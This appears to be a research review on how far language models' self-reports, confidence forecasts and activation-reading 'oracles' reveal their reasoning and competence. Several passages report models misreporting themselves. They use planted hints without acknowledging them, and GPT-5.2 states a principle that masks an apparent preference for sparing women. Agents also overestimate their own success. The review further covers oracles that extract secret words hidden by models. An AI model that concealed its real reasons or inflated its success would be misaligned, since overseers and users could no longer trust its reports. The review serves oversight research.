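Many earlier tests checked whether a model would mention a cue planted in its prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the cues were hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models fall for such cues less often, so these tests are becoming less informative. They asked instead whether a model's self-report helps an observer predict what it will do in a slightly different case.

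They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and its reasons. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the reasons and once with them. The observers were five other language models, and the two cases differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

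gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the reasons and 86% with them, the gain is the proportional reduction in errors, 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their self-reports carried information about their behaviour.

Any sensible reasons might have helped the observers, though, whoever wrote them. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the replacements helped almost as much. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the gain was 35.9% with the models' own reasons and 31.7% with the replacements. The smallest difference among the five families was 1.7 percentage points. The observers could therefore have learned most of what they did from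 another capable model that saw the same case and answer, and only a small part was specific to the model describing itself.

The reasons could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The two answers fit a preference for sparing women, which the stated principle hid.

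Some failures come from randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for one model, Qwen3-32B. An observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the model's reasons. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

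Like the income experiment, this test covers only the decision boundary, because the observers predicted the models' outputs, right or wrong.

### Whether models know things about themselves that others cannot

The small advantage of a model's own reasons raises the question of whether the model has privileged access to itself. A model has privileged access if it can report something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not work out. People, for example, know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat, while everyone else has to infer it.

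A model's report about itself can look like introspection without being so. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a study in which a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Later researchers asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, and it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, because it was judging the style of the text, as any reader could.

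The usual test compares two models that learn from the same evidence. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did. Song and colleagues disputed what this result means after comparing 21 models' statements about language with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), they concluded that the statements matched the probabilities because similar models behave similarly. A model resembles itself most, so it may predict itself well without introspection.

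Later results point both ways:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. They improved considerably, but each model learned to predict the other just as well.
- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier that saw only the numerical encoding of the input matched the models' own performance on the tasks it studied.
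- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success does not carry over easily from one task or model to another.

In another kind of study, researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, such as how much a product's price should matter. The models could then report the weights, while ordinary models' guesses had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the true values. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the fine-tuning may have taught the models a fact about their preferences, which they then recalled without observing any decision. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites similar work in which models fine-tuned to take risks could describe this tendency when asked.

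In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state. In this method, called concept injection, the researcher adds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and checks whether the model can report it. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can compare it with the model's answer. Lindsey distinguishes this from the self-prediction results. Lindsey thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learned concepts. That doesn't show that they are aware of how they process a question.

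The evidence supports the view that some models have limited privileged access to their own reasoning on some tasks. But it gives users little reason to accept a model's account of its reasoning without testing that account on another case.

### What calibration means

A user who wants to know when to rely on a model may need only its estimate, before or after each answer, of how likely the answer is to be right, and not its reasons. DARPA pursued this goal before chatbots became common. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, announced in 2019, sought learning systems that could assess their own competence at a task and report it to the people working with them.

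A model's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Its forecasts | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every question | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for the 60 it gets right, 85% for the 40 it gets wrong | No | 1.00 |
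| C | 90% for 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% for the other 50, of which it gets 15 right | Yes | 0.81 |

AUROC again measures how often a success got a higher forecast than a failure. Model A's forecasts are accurate on average but don't help the user decide which questions to rely on it for. Model B's forecasts separate its successes from its failures perfectly, but a user who took the numbers literally would rely on it far too often. Only model C's forecasts can be used without adjustment. A user who tolerates one error in ten can rely on it for the first 50 questions and look elsewhere for the rest.

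### Forecasting success before and during a task

Models predict their own accuracy on single questions moderately well. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite a study of trivia and drawings in which models did this about as well as people, or better. In their own first experiment, they asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

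In a second experiment, the models could learn from failure. Each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success paid a dollar and failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. At the end, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts, so they earned less because the forecasts were too optimistic.

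In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined longer tasks. They had three models repair or extend real software in 100 tasks. A separate run of the same model, which could read the code but not change it, forecast whether each attempt would succeed.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
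| Average forecast after seeing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the finished work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs in it | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models recognise failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences are too small to be sure. A plausible-looking repair seems to have raised their confidence. In one example, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the task required an exact setting that was hard to find. After reading the repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

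Telling the forecaster to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. In another example, it gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but 25% when it looked for bugs and found that a later step would discard the result. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad repairs by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues did better by rescaling its ordinary forecasts to fit the known results, which almost eliminated the calibration error. Like model A's forecasts in the earlier table, the rescaled forecasts were right on average but gave little information about any one repair.

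Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasts by the newest models

Current models still have this problem. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, worked for up to 18 hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. Afterwards, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its hidden score.

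All 14 models overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100. Their 80% confidence ranges contained the actual score in only 55% of runs. The models expected to score 5.5 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, but the actual drop was 18 points. In about half the runs, the model mentioned that its solution might not carry over to new cases, but those forecasts were just as far off as the others, so the warning did not help readers judge how well the solution would do.

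The forecasts still had some value for comparing attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight improved on a random choice by 41% as much as perfect knowledge would have. Cole and colleagues had also rejected tasks on which leading models did well, so a model with reasonable expectations about engineering work in general would forecast too high on the remaining tasks. The 21 points therefore probably exaggerate the model's overconfidence on ordinary work.

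Models misjudge how long their work will take in a similar way. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks. GPT-5.5's runs took about 18 minutes, so its forecasts were far too long. Claude's runs took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts were close overall, but they differed too little between short and long tasks. When one task took Claude twice as long as another, its forecast was only about 18% higher.

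### Training a model on its own results

A model can learn to forecast better if training rewards it for accurate forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence c, from 0 to 1, at each step of a simulated household task. When the task ended, Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the main part of the reward for each forecast was

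reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Under this rule, the agent gets its highest average score by stating its real chance of success. If that chance is 30%, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.43. Training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent worse at the tasks.

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. The first skill is more useful to a user learning the limits of the model's competence, because it helps them decide what to delegate. The result comes from one small model in simple environments, and the training depended on knowing the outcome of every attempt.

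Users who can't retrain a model can look for errors in its answers to easier questions. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes a proposal to break a question into smaller ones that the user can check. The New York lawyers could have asked the model for the court, date and page of each case and looked these up. A model that gets such details wrong is probably unreliable on the main question too.

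### Asking a second model

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train another model to read its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process a text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call this second model an activation oracle. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers run the first model on a text and copy some of its activations.
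2. They give the oracle a question, such as "What is the model's goal?", with placeholder symbols in front of it, and add the copied activations to the oracle's own at those symbols.
3. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the copied one, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of the copied activation at a strength it can process. The oracle starts as a copy of the first model and learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions given to the first model, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others are about which words came just before or after the copied activations.

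To test whether an oracle reads the activations correctly, researchers need a fact that they know but the first model never writes down. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did at least as well as the best methods that only question the model.

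A user of an oracle that is right 21% of the time still has to work out when to believe it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle for its confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one about the same secret word. Asking it the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

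Tests of this kind can also overstate an oracle's ability. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles made things up when asked for detail. Some apparent successes came from decoding the text near the activations and paraphrasing it, which a person could have done by reading that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training examples. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that extra training can leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal.

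*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a check that doesn't require a known secret. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will differ from the original. A close match shows that the description carries the information, but not that every sentence in it is true. The two models train together, so the second could learn to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader.

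A model's activations may also indicate when it is about to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which a simple classifier could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence gave almost no information. The activations therefore contained some information about the model's limits that was missing from its self-report. Researchers still need answers that someone has marked right or wrong to build such a classifier.
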